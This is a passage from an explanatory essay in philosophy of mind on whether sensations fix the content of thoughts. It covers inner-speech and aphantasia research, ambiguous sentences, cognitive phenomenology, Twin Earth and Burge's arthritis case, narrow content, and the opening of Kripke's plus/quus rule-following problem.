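The people with less inner speech did worse at remembering words. After reading a list of five unrelated words, they put an average of 3.7 in the right position, compared with 4.2 for the others. They were also worse at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. When the names had similar spellings, as "bone" and "cone" do, they recognised 84% of the rhymes, compared with 92% for the others. For rhymes with different spellings, such as "drawer" and "door", the figures were 78% and 84%. In both tasks the gap disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud, although the sample was small for such a comparison.

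In another task, people alternately added 3 to a number and subtracted 3 from the next, with nothing on the screen to remind them which to do. Those with less inner speech got 93% right and the others 95%, which is not a reliable difference. The groups also performed alike when judging whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

So inner speech seems to help most when the task is about how words sound. A person deciding whether "drawer" rhymes with "door" may well base the judgement on the inner sounds. People who use less inner speech seem to do arithmetic about equally well. But the questionnaire measures how often people use inner speech, not whether they can, and the low group may have used it during the sums. The study therefore doesn't compare people who think in words with people who don't. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences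 in performance but finds no good evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely.

### Aphantasia and the visual cortex

People with aphantasia cannot form mental pictures at will. According to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025), they make up about 4% of the population and do not report difficulty understanding speech or writing. Someone with aphantasia can thus understand the sentence "A horse is in the kitchen" without picturing a horse.

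Researchers usually identify aphantasia by questionnaire, but some independent evidence suggests that the reports are accurate. *Missing images* (2025) notes that imagining things has less effect on the pupils of people with aphantasia and on what they see next. They also recall fewer details of their own past, including details of time, place and emotion as well as visual ones. Frightening stories affect them less than they affect other people, but frightening pictures affect them about as much. Images therefore seem to matter for remembering and for being moved by a story, even if understanding the story does not require them.

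In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to record activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, while people tried to imagine things. They could decode what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, although these people reported seeing nothing in their mind's eye. In studies of this kind, researchers train a computer program to match patterns of activity to content, then test it on new patterns. If it does better than chance, the activity carries information about the content.

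Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, told UNSW in *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) disagree in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*. They argue that the brain activity patterns in people with aphantasia should not count as imagery of any kind because, unlike the patterns usually found during imagery, they did not resemble those that go with seeing.

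Scholz and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, because brain activity can carry information about a thing without being a picture of it. *Aphantasia: Not the problem of neural representation?* is a study of four people, three of them with aphantasia. They briefly saw two striped patterns and then had to remember the angle of one of them for 11 seconds. The researchers could decode the remembered angle from early visual cortex in all four people. The activity there could be a hidden image, or it could record the angle in some other form.

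An unconscious image would not be a sensory state, since nothing would appear to the person. Aphantasia is therefore good evidence that people can think about visible things without picturing them, whichever side is right about the visual cortex. The decoding matters more for Barsalou and Prinz, who allow the sensory processes in thinking to be unconscious. It gives them a possible reply to aphantasia, but the reply is not yet confirmed. Aphantasia doesn't show that people can think without any sensations, because someone without mental pictures may still think in inner words.

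### What reports can and cannot settle

Introspective reports are most useful for finding out whether people noticed an image or a word at a particular moment. They are more convincing when they are prompt, when they contradict what the person expected, and when they agree with measurements such as pupil response. They are much less useful for telling a very faint image from no image, a question that Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists could not settle. Hurlburt and Akhter do not try to settle it. They claim only that people experience no words or images in unsymbolized thinking, and they take no position on what underlies the experience.

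Even if Ana accurately listed every image, word and thought she had in the last minute, with exact times, her list would not show whether the picture of the suitcase was part of her thought or only accompanied it. Parks (2022), in *Why Shouldn't We Think that Cognition Has Proprietary Phenomenal Character?*, suggests that introspection may not reveal to people how their thoughts and feelings are related.

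If people sometimes think without images or words, then images and words are not essential parts of thinking. They could still be parts of some thoughts, just as lyrics are part of some songs even though other songs have none.

### Parts and fixing are independent

A sensation may or may not be part of a thought, and it may or may not fix the thought's content. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

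| | The sensation fixes the content | The sensation does not fix the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It is part of the thought** | The image in a thought that consists of nothing else, if strong imagism were true | An inner sentence that gets its meaning from an unconscious representation, as Prinz proposes |
| **It is not part of the thought** | A tingle that differs for every thought | A tune that happens to be going through the thinker's head |

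Suppose the laws of nature guaranteed that every thought caused a tingle in the fingers, and that thoughts with different contents caused different tingles. Ana could not then go from thinking that the cat is behind the suitcase to thinking that nothing is there without feeling a different tingle. Her tingles would fix the content of her thoughts, but they would be effects of those thoughts rather than parts of them.

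If the reports of unsymbolized thinking are accurate, they count more directly against the claim that sensations fix a thought's content than against the claim that sensations are parts of thoughts. Evelyn was wondering which internet provider was cheaper, without words or pictures in her mind. She could presumably have wondered which was faster in the same way, with the same advertisement on the television and the same mug in her hand. Her sensations would have been the same, but her thought would have been different. But we can learn little from this about whether Ana's mental picture of a suitcase is part of her thought.

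## One sentence with two readings: the same sensations with different thoughts

Evelyn reported a thought without words. Ambiguous sentences raise a similar issue for thoughts in words, because a person can silently say the same sentence twice and mean something different each time. Horgan and Tienson (2002) use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring". If Ana says it to herself on the way home from her aunt's house, she is probably thinking that going to see relatives can be boring. If Ben says it to himself while his uncle is staying with him, he is probably thinking that relatives who come to stay can be boring. If relatives were always dull as hosts but lively as guests, Ana's thought would be true and Ben's false.

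The sentence has two readings because "visiting" can name an activity or describe the relatives, and "can be" fits both, whereas "is" would fit only the activity and "are" only the relatives. "Time flies" is also ambiguous. It usually means that time passes quickly, but it could also be an instruction to measure how fast some flies are moving. Horgan and Tienson hold that the inner sound can be the same on both readings while the experience as a whole is quite different. Many philosophers who try this on themselves agree, but some notice no difference.

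Two similar examples involve foreign languages. Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. Both hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker understands them, and their experiences seem to differ. In Uriah Kriegel's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, two languages have words that look and sound identical. The same report is about a faraway war in one language and is a children's bedtime story in the other, so a speaker of each language understands it, but they understand different things.

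### Two conclusions

One conclusion from these examples is that sensory states do not fix thoughts. This conclusion requires only that Ana and Ben have the same sensations and different thoughts, whether or not either of them notices anything else about the experience.

The other conclusion is that thinking has a feel of its own. This also requires that Ana's experience as a whole feel different from Ben's, and that a non-sensory feeling be the best explanation of the difference. The main rival explanation is that their sensations differ after all.

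The following three claims cannot all be true:

- Ana and Ben have the same sensations.
- Their experiences as a whole feel different.
- All feelings are sensory.

The table gives the result of rejecting each claim while keeping the other two.

| Claim rejected | Does thinking have its own feel? | Does the example show that sensations do not fix thoughts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All feelings are sensory | Yes | Yes |
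| The experiences feel different | The example gives no reason to think so | Yes |
| The sensations are the same | The example gives no reason to think so | No |

### The conservative reply

Tim Bayne calls the view that all feelings are sensory "conservatism". Conservatives usually deny that the sensations are the same in both readings. Michael Tye and Briggs Wright list five kinds of sensory feeling: perceptions, bodily sensations, mental images, inner speech and emotions. A fair comparison would have to hold all five constant, and conservatives say that the examples do not.

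Prinz gives the fullest version of this reply in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010). He thinks that understanding a sentence changes a person's sensations. Someone who learns that "ng'ombe" is Swahili for "cow" will probably picture a cow, and someone who learns that "habari gani" is a question will repeat it with a rising pitch. Understanding a question also brings possible answers to mind, and understanding can cause emotions, which Prinz regards as feelings of changes in the body.

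The reply is strong against the French news example. Joseph Levine points out in *Cognitive Phenomenology: Accessibility vs. Acquaintance* that a listener who knows a language hears pauses and patterns of emphasis that other listeners miss. The reply also works well against Kriegel's example, since a war report and a bedtime story are likely to cause different mental images and emotions.

Ambiguous sentences in a familiar language are harder for conservatives to explain, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues. Still, Ana may picture her aunt's living room while Ben pictures his uncle on the sofa. They may also group or stress the words differently, because the two readings have different grammar. "I am going to the bank" is a better example because its grammar is the same whether the bank lends money or borders a river. Pictures and emotions could still differ, but a person can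 understand the sentence either way without having any.

Strawson also argues against conservatism by imagining someone who has three equally interesting thoughts. If all feelings were sensory, he says, the thoughts might differ in feel only in how their inner words sound, and life would be much duller than it is. Prinz answers with the sentence "The rat entered the factory", which could be about a rodent or a strikebreaker. Both thoughts may be interesting, but they bring different pictures to mind, and different words and pictures follow. Prinz admits that very abstract thoughts, such as those about a mathematical problem, are the hardest for him to explain.

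In a comment on Prinz's essay, William Lycan asks why there must be imagery in every case. Prinz doesn't claim to have proved that there must, but he treats conservatism as the default because one kind of feeling is simpler than two. Another commentator objects that it would also be simpler if all respiratory infections had the same cause, but some come from viruses and others from bacteria. Simplicity is a good reason to look for a sensory difference between Ana and Ben, but if neither of them can find one, it is only weak evidence that the difference exists.

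### Whether the reply rescues the claim that sensations fix thoughts

If the conservatives are right that people who understand a sentence differently nearly always have different images, emphasis or emotions, Kriegel's and Strawson's examples would not show that people can have the same sensations and different thoughts. But this might still be possible, so it would not follow that sensations fix thoughts.

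The conservatives' own explanation makes it look possible to have the same sensations with different thoughts. On their account, the images and emotions are mostly effects of understanding, and the same kind of understanding can have different effects. Ana could picture her aunt on a sofa both when she thinks about going to see relatives and when she thinks about relatives coming to stay, and her aunt might bore her equally in both places. To rescue the claim, a conservative would need a reason why some other sensation must always differ, like the imaginary tingle that is different for every thought. The list of ways in which understanding can affect sensation doesn't provide one.

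These conservatives also do not need the claim. Prinz's account of inner speech allows the same words to accompany different unconscious contents. He thinks people who hear words in their heads confuse being aware of a word with being aware of what it represents, because related words and pictures come to mind so easily. Carruthers, Veillet and Robinson do not tie a thought to any particular sensation either.

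The conservative reply is a good answer to the argument that thinking has its own feel, but it gives little support to the claim that sensations fix thoughts. It does make that claim harder to refute with an ordinary example, because a critic has to rule out small differences in imagery and emphasis. The sentence about the bank and Ana's private use of the word "megagon" both come close to ruling them out.

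### How specific the feel of a thought might be

If thinking has its own feel, that feel could take several forms. Elijah Chudnoff's minimal version of cognitive phenomenology requires only that some thinking puts people in states that no sensations alone could put them in. For example, a birdwatcher's knowledge might change how a sparrow looks to her without adding any feeling that isn't visual.

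A stronger version is that thinking has a *proprietary* feel, one that occurs only in thought. Pitt (2011), in *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, describes this feel as being as different from sight and sound as they are from each other.

The feel of a thought is *individuative* if thoughts with different contents feel different and thoughts with the same content feel the same. If every thought came with a general feeling of understanding or of confusion, thinking could have a proprietary feel that was not individuative. If every thought came with its own picture, the feel would be individuative but not proprietary, because people can also have pictures when they aren't thinking.

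Strawson's two listeners support a proprietary feel at most, because a general feeling of understanding would explain the difference between them. Kriegel's report and the ambiguous sentences are better evidence that different contents feel different. But none of these examples tests whether the same content always feels the same.

Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reports an experiment on himself that suggests the same thought can come with different experiences. He thought that George Bush was president of the United States and found himself picturing and hearing one of Bush's speeches, as CNN might have shown it. After doodling and walking around the room, he had the same thought again, with nothing "distinctly Bush-like" about the experience.

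A defender of an individuative feel could answer that only the pictures and sounds changed, while the feel of the thought stayed the same. Wilson's report can't rule this out, and he acknowledges that he might have been wrong about how the second thought felt, or even about what he was thinking. His experiment also isn't evidence against the claim that the feel of a thought fixes its content, because two different feelings could each be sufficient for the same content, just as two different inputs can produce the same activation in a network.

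However, the experiment does cause trouble for Horgan and Tienson's method. They ask readers to pay attention to their own experience, and Wilson did so with a different result. He recommends trying it with a class of students, whose reports vary wildly, and suspects that people's theories influence what they find. Levine is puzzled by such disagreement. Philosophers who deny that colours and pains have special inner qualities still know what their opponents are talking about, whereas opponents of cognitive phenomenology say they can find no such feel in thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia mentions that people may simply differ in whether their thinking has a feel, but most philosophers dismiss this possibility.

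### Content that comes from feeling

Horgan and Tienson also argue for phenomenal intentionality, which is the aboutness a mental state has because of how it feels to be in it. In their view, for example, any experience that feels like seeing a crooked picture on a wall represents that there is a crooked picture there, even if the whole scene is a hallucination.

Horgan and Tienson define the idea using phenomenal duplicates, two creatures whose experiences have always felt exactly the same. They claim that there is a kind of content, common in human mental life, that any two phenomenal duplicates must share. This resembles the claim that a person's whole history of sensations fixes what they are thinking, but it covers every feeling, including any that belongs to thinking itself. One can therefore accept it and still deny that sensations fix thoughts. Horgan and Tienson also hold that mental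 states have this content *by virtue of* how they feel, which is a stronger claim than that feeling fixes the content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three forms of the view. In the weak form, some states with content have it because of how they feel. In the moderate form, all other states with content get it at least partly from those states. In the strong form, there are no other states with content.

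The forms differ over Ana's belief that cats like dark corners, which doesn't feel like anything while she is asleep. The weak form leaves open where the belief's content comes from. A defender of the moderate form might say that it comes from the conscious thoughts the belief disposes her to have. Defenders of the strong form, such as David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici, deny that the belief is a state with content and think Ana merely has a disposition to think certain things.

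Whether thinking has its own feel matters most to the strong form. If thinking had no feel of its own, and Ana and Ben had the same sensations while thinking about relatives, the strong form would imply that their thoughts had the same content. Pitt avoids this implication by holding that thinking has a rich feel. Mendelovici believes the feel of thought is too thin to supply all the content people ordinarily attribute to thoughts, and concludes that much of this content is not, strictly speaking, content of the thoughts.

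Brian Loar's moderate form limits phenomenal intentionality to perception and other sensory states. He holds that thoughts get much of their content from their connections with one another and, eventually, with those states. On this account, Ana and Ben could have the same feelings at a given moment and still think different things, because their thoughts could be connected to different perceptions and memories.

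### Knowing what one is thinking

Pitt has an argument for cognitive phenomenology that does not depend on comparing two experiences. When Ana silently says "visiting relatives can be boring", she normally knows at once which of the two thoughts she is having. She doesn't need to observe her own behaviour or work it out. Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, argues as follows:

1. People can identify their conscious thoughts by introspection, without inference.
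2. They could not do this unless each type of conscious thought had a feel that is found only in thinking, is different from the feel of every other thought, and constitutes the thought's content.
3. So each type of conscious thought has such a feel.

Pitt uses different terms from those above. He calls a thought's feel "distinctive" if it differs from the feel of every other thought, and "individuative" only if it constitutes the thought's content.

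Pitt supports the second premise by comparing introspection with sight. To see that something is a dog, a person must first pick it out from its surroundings by how it looks. Similarly, he thinks, a person can pick out a thought only by how it feels. But a green apple can look brown in strange light, whereas a sensation that feels painful must be a pain. Pitt concludes that in introspection people identify a mental state by the features that make it the state it is.

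Prinz replies that people know what they are thinking because they hear the words in their heads. Pitt answers that someone could hear the words without knowing what they mean. Ambiguous sentences strengthen this answer, because Ana and Ben hear the same words and each knows which thought they are having. Prinz could add that other words and pictures come to mind too, such as the long drive to the aunt's house. But Ana seems to know what she means before she thinks of the drive.

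Carruthers rejects the first premise because he thinks that people always infer what they are thinking, as he suggested about the beeper reports. Pitt objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To know by introspection that she had made the inference, Ana would have to identify the thoughts she inferred from, which would take further inferences. The regress arises only if she has to be aware of making the inference. Pitt argues that she does, because otherwise her knowledge would not really be introspective, but Carruthers could accept that it isn't.

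One could also accept the first premise and reject the second. Perhaps Ana's brain has a reliable mechanism that gives her a correct belief about what she is thinking whenever she has a conscious thought. She would need neither inference nor any special feel. Pitt replies that having such a belief is not the same as identifying the thought. If a dog in the room merely caused someone to believe that a dog was there, having that belief would not amount to seeing that it was a dog.

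Levine thinks Pitt's argument begs the question, and this seems right. Everyone can agree that Ana knows what she is thinking without working it out, and a reliable mechanism would explain that. Pitt needs the stronger claim that she knows it by attending to something present in her experience. People who deny that thoughts have their own feel have no reason to grant this claim.

### Seeing a blue wall and thinking of one

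Another objection to cognitive phenomenology concerns experiences that have the same content but feel different. Tim Bayne and Tom McClelland call it the matching content challenge. Lennon, in *In Defense of Cognitive Phenomenology*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Each distinctive feeling of thinking is the same thing as representing some content.
2. Each distinctive feeling of perceiving is also the same thing as representing some content.
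3. Seeing that there is a blue wall ahead and thinking that there is one have the same content.
4. So seeing the wall and thinking of it should have some feeling in common.
5. But they seem to have none.

The challenge depends on the strong claim that feelings *are* representings of content. The weaker claim that content fixes feelings would not be enough. For example, a number fixes both its double and its square, but the two are usually different.

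In *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Perception/Cognition Divide*, Kriegel finds it hard to defend the response that seeing and thinking never have the same content. People can think about colours and shapes as well as see them, so the difference can't be that thoughts are about more abstract things. Some philosophers say instead that thinking requires concepts and seeing does not. Kriegel accepts that people can see many shades for which they have no concept, but regards this as an accident of human psychology. He imagines a creature with a concept for every shade of red and every polygon with up to a million sides. Such a creature could still see a red chiliagon (a thousand-sided polygon) as well as think about one.

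Lennon accepts that the contents match and offers two other answers. One is that a feeling depends on how a person represents something as well as on what they represent. Seeing and thinking are different ways of representing, and each changes what the content contributes so much that no common feeling remains. Lennon notes that defenders of a similar view about perception need an answer too, since hearing something overhead and seeing it there seem to have no feeling in common.

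This is a reasonable answer, but it fits poorly with Horgan and Tienson's other observation that wondering whether rabbits have tails feels partly the same as thinking that rabbits have tails, because the two share the same content. Lennon applies the idea of transformation to wondering and judging as well, so the content makes no separate contribution to how either feels. Anyone who gives this answer must therefore reject Horgan and Tienson's report or explain it another way.

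Lennon's other answer is that seeing the wall and thinking of it do have a feeling in common. Seeing scarlet feels different from seeing crimson, yet both are experiences of seeing red. In the same way, seeing a blue wall and thinking of one could be two specific forms of a more general feeling of representing a blue wall. People overlook the similarity because the difference between seeing and thinking is so striking.

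This would keep the link between content and feeling, but it would also weaken the argument from ambiguous sentences. If people can fail to notice a feeling that two of their experiences share, they might also fail to notice a slight difference in emphasis or imagery between two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring". Such a difference would be enough for a conservative to explain why the readings feel different.

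## The tree picture and Twin Earth: content that depends on the surroundings

Ana and Ben may have the same sensations when they silently say "Visiting relatives can be boring", but their brains presumably differ, since Ana would go on to talk about trips to her aunt's house and Ben about his uncle on the sofa. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge described thinkers who seem to match even in their brains and in what they would go on to say, but who still think different things. These examples are the main support for externalism, the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or history.

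### A picture of a tree

The simplest example, from Putnam's *Brains in a vat* (1981), involves humans on another planet who have never seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of one. The people wonder whether it shows a building, a canopy or an animal, and never guess correctly. One of them then has a mental image exactly like that of someone on Earth picturing a tree. The image represents a tree for the person on Earth but only a strange object for the person on the other planet.

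This image still has a distant connection with trees, because someone made the picture to show one. Putnam then supposes that spilled paint produced the "picture" instead. The mental image is the same as before, but it no longer has any connection with trees.

Putnam thinks the same is true of words. Suppose a hypnotist convinces a man who knows no Japanese that he understands it. Japanese sentences that happen to describe trees run through the man's head, along with a feeling of understanding and images like the one from the spilled paint. If someone asked him what the sentences meant, he would discover that he couldn't say. Everything passing through his mind might be just like what passes through the mind of a Japanese speaker thinking about trees, but he isn't thinking about trees. Putnam concludes that neither images nor words represent anything by themselves.

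The hypnotized man is a good counterexample to the claim that images, inner words and a general feeling of understanding together fix a thought's content, but a weaker one to David Pitt's claim that every thought has its own feel. Pitt could reply that the man feels as if he understands something but lacks the particular feeling of thinking about trees, so his experience doesn't match the Japanese speaker's.

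Neither story shows that content depends on the surroundings. The hypnotized man cannot answer questions about trees, and the people with the spilled paint have no beliefs about trunks or leaves. An internalist, who holds that what is inside a thinker fixes the content of their thoughts, can use these missing beliefs and abilities to explain why these people aren't thinking about trees. An example that challenges internalism must keep beliefs and abilities the same too.

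### Twin Earth

Putnam had already published an example like this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He was attacking two assumptions that philosophers had usually made together. One was that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both were correct, two people in the same psychological state would have to use a word for the same things.

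Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water". But it isn't H₂O; it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same feelings and say the same things to themselves. According to Putnam, Oscar's word "water" is nonetheless true only of H₂O, and his double's only of XYZ.

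One might object that in 1750 the word was true of both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam replies that people who learn "water" from a sample take it to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Science has to find out which liquids are the same. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called the contents of a lake "water", he would have made a mistake that nobody at the time could correct.

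This seems right for people who already thought of water as one kind of stuff, but we can't easily tell what speakers in 1750 would have said. Burge's *Other Bodies* avoids the question by setting the story at a time when scientists on both planets know the chemistry, and comparing two people who don't know it.

In another example, Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each is the same, roughly that of a common tree that loses its leaves. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, because other people can tell the difference and he relies on them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. "Elm" and "beech" sound different, so an internalist could say that he is in a different psychological state when he thinks each word. Putnam answers by imagining a Twin Earth where people have switched the two words. His double there has exactly the same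 things in mind when he says "elm", but he is talking about beeches.

### From words to thoughts

Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". But he was writing about words, and described Oscar and his double as having the same thoughts. Burge argues that their thoughts must differ too. If a man on Earth hopes there is water within twenty miles, his double hopes there is XYZ within twenty miles, though neither would put it in chemical terms.

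A critic might say that the two hopes have the same content and merely concern different things. Burge accepts this account of a simpler case, in which Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false, but his way of thinking would have been the same. Burge thinks "water" is different because it isn't a word like "this", which refers to one apple now and another later. As English speakers use it, "water" is true of the same stuff wherever they are. So the difference between water and XYZ is part of what the two men think, not just of their surroundings.

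### Water in the body

Oscar and his double cannot be exact physical duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out that about 60% of the human body is water, so Oscar's brain contains H₂O while his double's presumably contains XYZ. An internalist could then attribute the difference in their thoughts to this difference in their brains.

Some philosophers tell readers to ignore the water in the doubles' bodies. It is better to use "aluminum" or "elm" instead of "water", as Burge suggests. People don't need any elm in their bodies to think about elms, so the doubles can match molecule for molecule.

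McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, prefers to specify only that the doubles have the same experiences, without mentioning their brains. Farkas, in *What is externalism?*, also thinks the skin is the wrong place to draw the line between internal and external. This makes sense if the question is whether experience fixes content. Two people might have infections that feel the same but come from different germs. The difference would be as hidden from them as the chemistry of a lake, even though it is inside their bodies. But testing whether *brain states* fix content requires doubles whose brains match, so the elm version is better for that.

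### A patient with arthritis

The surroundings that matter can also be social. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

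Burge then imagines that the man had lived exactly the same life, from birth to the moment he tells the doctor of his fear, but in a different community. There, doctors use "arthritis" for various other ailments as well, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. The man has the same body, pains and images, and the same words run through his head. He learned the word the same way, from casual conversation or reading.

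In this community, Burge argues, the man isn't thinking about arthritis, because nobody there has taught him a word that means arthritis. The thought he expresses with "I have arthritis in my thigh" is false in the first community but can be true in the second. This argument applies to many more words than the Twin Earth one does, since it requires only that a person partly misunderstand a word and be willing to accept correction.

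### Further than ambiguous sentences

The table compares these examples with the ambiguous sentence. In each row, the two thinkers have different thoughts, or one has a thought the other lacks.

| Example | Sensations | What they are disposed to say and do | Brains | Relevant difference in surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Visiting relatives can be boring" | Same | Different | Presumably different | None needed |
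| The hypnotized man and a Japanese speaker | Same | Different | Presumably different | Past contact with trees and with Japanese |
| "Elm" on Earth and Twin Earth | Same | Same | Same | Which trees people call "elms" |
| "Arthritis" in two communities | Same | Same | Same | Which ailments people call "arthritis" |

In the first two rows, a neuroscientist who can't find the thought in the brain activity that goes with the sensations can look for a finer difference elsewhere in the brain. In the last two rows, there is no such difference. If some state of Putnam's brain were sufficient for thinking about elms, his double would be in that state too and so would also be thinking about elms. So if externalists are right, no brain state is sufficient for this kind of content, and in that sense it has no neural correlate, however detailed the scan. The premise that every difference in thought goes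 with a difference in the brain is then false for such content.

The brain could still help fix the content, since a brain state together with the right surroundings and history may be enough. Externalism is also compatible with using brain scans to find out what people are thinking. A program trained on scans of people from one community might distinguish thoughts about elms from thoughts about gold every time, because it would never be given a scan of anyone's double.

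The examples also count against the claim that a person's sensory history fixes the content of their thoughts, which the polygons and the ambiguous sentences did not rule out. Burge's patient has had the same sensations since birth in both communities, but has different thoughts in each.

The Twin Earth argument doesn't work for every thought. Chalmers, in *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, contrasts "water" with "zero". If people use "zero" without relying on others for its meaning, their doubles must be talking about zero too. The same is presumably true of the number of sides in the thought of a chiliagon. Brian Loar, an internalist, also puts words such as "and" and "all" in this group, and lists "cause" and "physical object" among the debatable cases.

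### Narrow content

Most internalists accept at least part of what Putnam and Burge say and reply that there are two kinds of content. Wide content depends on the surroundings. Narrow content is what any two internally identical thinkers must share. For example, Oscar and his double might both think, roughly, that the clear liquid in the local lakes quenches thirst.

One way to picture narrow content is as a function, a rule that gives a definite result for each input. The input is the thinker's surroundings and the result is the wide content:

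- *f*(Earth) = H₂O quenches thirst
- *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ quenches thirst

Oscar and his double have the same *f*, so their brains could fix *f* even though they don't fix its results. If they do, a search for finer brain correlates of *f* could succeed.

Horgan and Tienson develop this idea with what they call grounding presuppositions. People who think about cats presuppose that certain small, furry, meowing creatures belong to a natural kind. If the creatures on Twin Earth are robots controlled from Mars, an Earth person's belief that cats are animals is true and their double's matching belief is false. But both people share the same presupposition, which determines what could count as a "cat" for them. Horgan and Tienson conclude that narrow content is more basic than wide content.

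Burge would object to the phrase "in the local lakes" because he denies that "water" implicitly refers to the speaker's location. He seems to be right about the English word, but Oscar and his double could share a way of thinking that the word doesn't express. Loar holds in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* that reports of the form "he thinks that..." mostly capture socially shared concepts, and that people often convey how someone is thinking of a thing without putting it into words.

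### Matching brains in vats

The best-known argument for narrow content uses a brain in a vat. A computer gives the brain the same stimulation that a matching brain receives in a normal body. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes she is lying on the beach sipping a frappé, and so does her double in the vat. Their mental lives seem to match, although her belief may be true and her double's is false.

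Horgan and Tienson give a good reason to think that at least the experiences would match. A frappé affects a person's experience only through her sense organs, which affect her nerves, which affect her brain. If something else produced the same brain activity, she would have the same experience.

Calling the double's belief false assumes that she is thinking about a beach. An externalist can reply that a brain that has always been in a vat has no more connection with beaches than the people with the spilled paint have with trees. Putnam holds that such a brain could not think about trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains that he uses this to argue that people can know they are not brains in vats.

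Loar agrees with Putnam about reference but not about everything else. He describes a person who sees a series of what look like identical lemons and thinks each time, "That's yellow." Some of the lemons are hallucinations, but all the thoughts seem to point at something in the same way, even when there is no lemon. Loar thinks an isolated brain's thoughts would also have this felt "directedness", although he doubts they could refer even to spatial relations such as being between two things. He grants that being able to imagine such a brain doesn't prove that its thoughts have content.

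Wilson objects that people's intuitions about these brains already depend on their theories. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, add that there is too little reason to think the feel of an experience determines even a person's perceptual beliefs. The vat case is therefore good evidence that matching brains have matching experiences, but it will persuade few externalists that they have matching thoughts.

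### Internalists who reject the compromise

Katalin Farkas and David Pitt think that Loar, Horgan and Tienson concede too much. In *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise*, Farkas (2008) argues that people who accept narrow content of this kind need not also accept external content.

In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt concentrates on the arthritis example. He agrees that it is natural to say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. But people often describe each other's beliefs in ways that are good enough for practical purposes but not literally true. If the patient's own concept covers ailments of the thigh, he may be thinking the same thing in both communities, and Burge's argument fails.

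Pitt also argues that a single belief should not have two contents. Suppose Paul thinks that some of the animals people call "cats" are giant salamanders that look like cats. He sees one of these supposed salamanders in his neighbour's yard and mutters something about "that cat". His aunt overhears and reports that he believes there is a cat in the yard. If her report is literally true, Paul's belief has the wide content that a feline mammal is there, but he thinks of the animal as a feline amphibian and knows that nothing can be both.

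This is awkward for anyone who holds that Paul believes both contents. It is less awkward if the wide content specifies only which animals his word picks out, but then that content is less clearly part of his thought. Pitt's objection has less force against Twin Earth, because Oscar doesn't misunderstand "water". To resist that example, an internalist has to say either that Oscar's thought is equally true of both liquids or that the liquid it refers to is not part of its content.

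None of these internalists holds that a person's sensory state at a given moment fixes what they are thinking. Loar also appeals to a thought's connections with other thoughts, and Pitt to a feeling found only in thinking. Externalists grant that the doubles' sensations are exactly alike, since their examples depend on it. They can also allow that sensations help to determine wide content, as long as the surroundings do too.

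## Plus and quus: whether any feeling can fix a rule

The Twin Earth argument didn't seem to apply to numbers, because people who use "zero" without relying on others seem to mean zero wherever they live. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work to ask what makes it true that a person who uses the plus sign means addition. The problem arises regardless of the person's surroundings and applies to feelings as well as images and words.

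### Two rules that fit the same past

Kripke defines a rule he calls quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke picked 57 arbitrarily, but everyone has some limit of this kind. When asked for 68 + 57, Ana answers 125. A sceptic objects that she has always meant quus by "+", so to stay consistent she should have said 5. Kripke agrees that this is a wild suggestion, but Ana's past sums do not refute it. Her answers of 22 to 12 + 10 and 112 to 56 + 56 were right whether she meant plus or quus.

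The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and questions only whether Ana's plus sign stood for the sum. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that the sceptic allows her to know everything about her past behaviour, her mental life and her body. If she still can't find anything that made her mean plus, the sceptic concludes that there was nothing to find. Wright (1984) explains in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* how the doubt spreads to the present. Whatever is true of Ana today will be part of her past tomorrow, when she will be no better able to find what she meant by the plus sign today.

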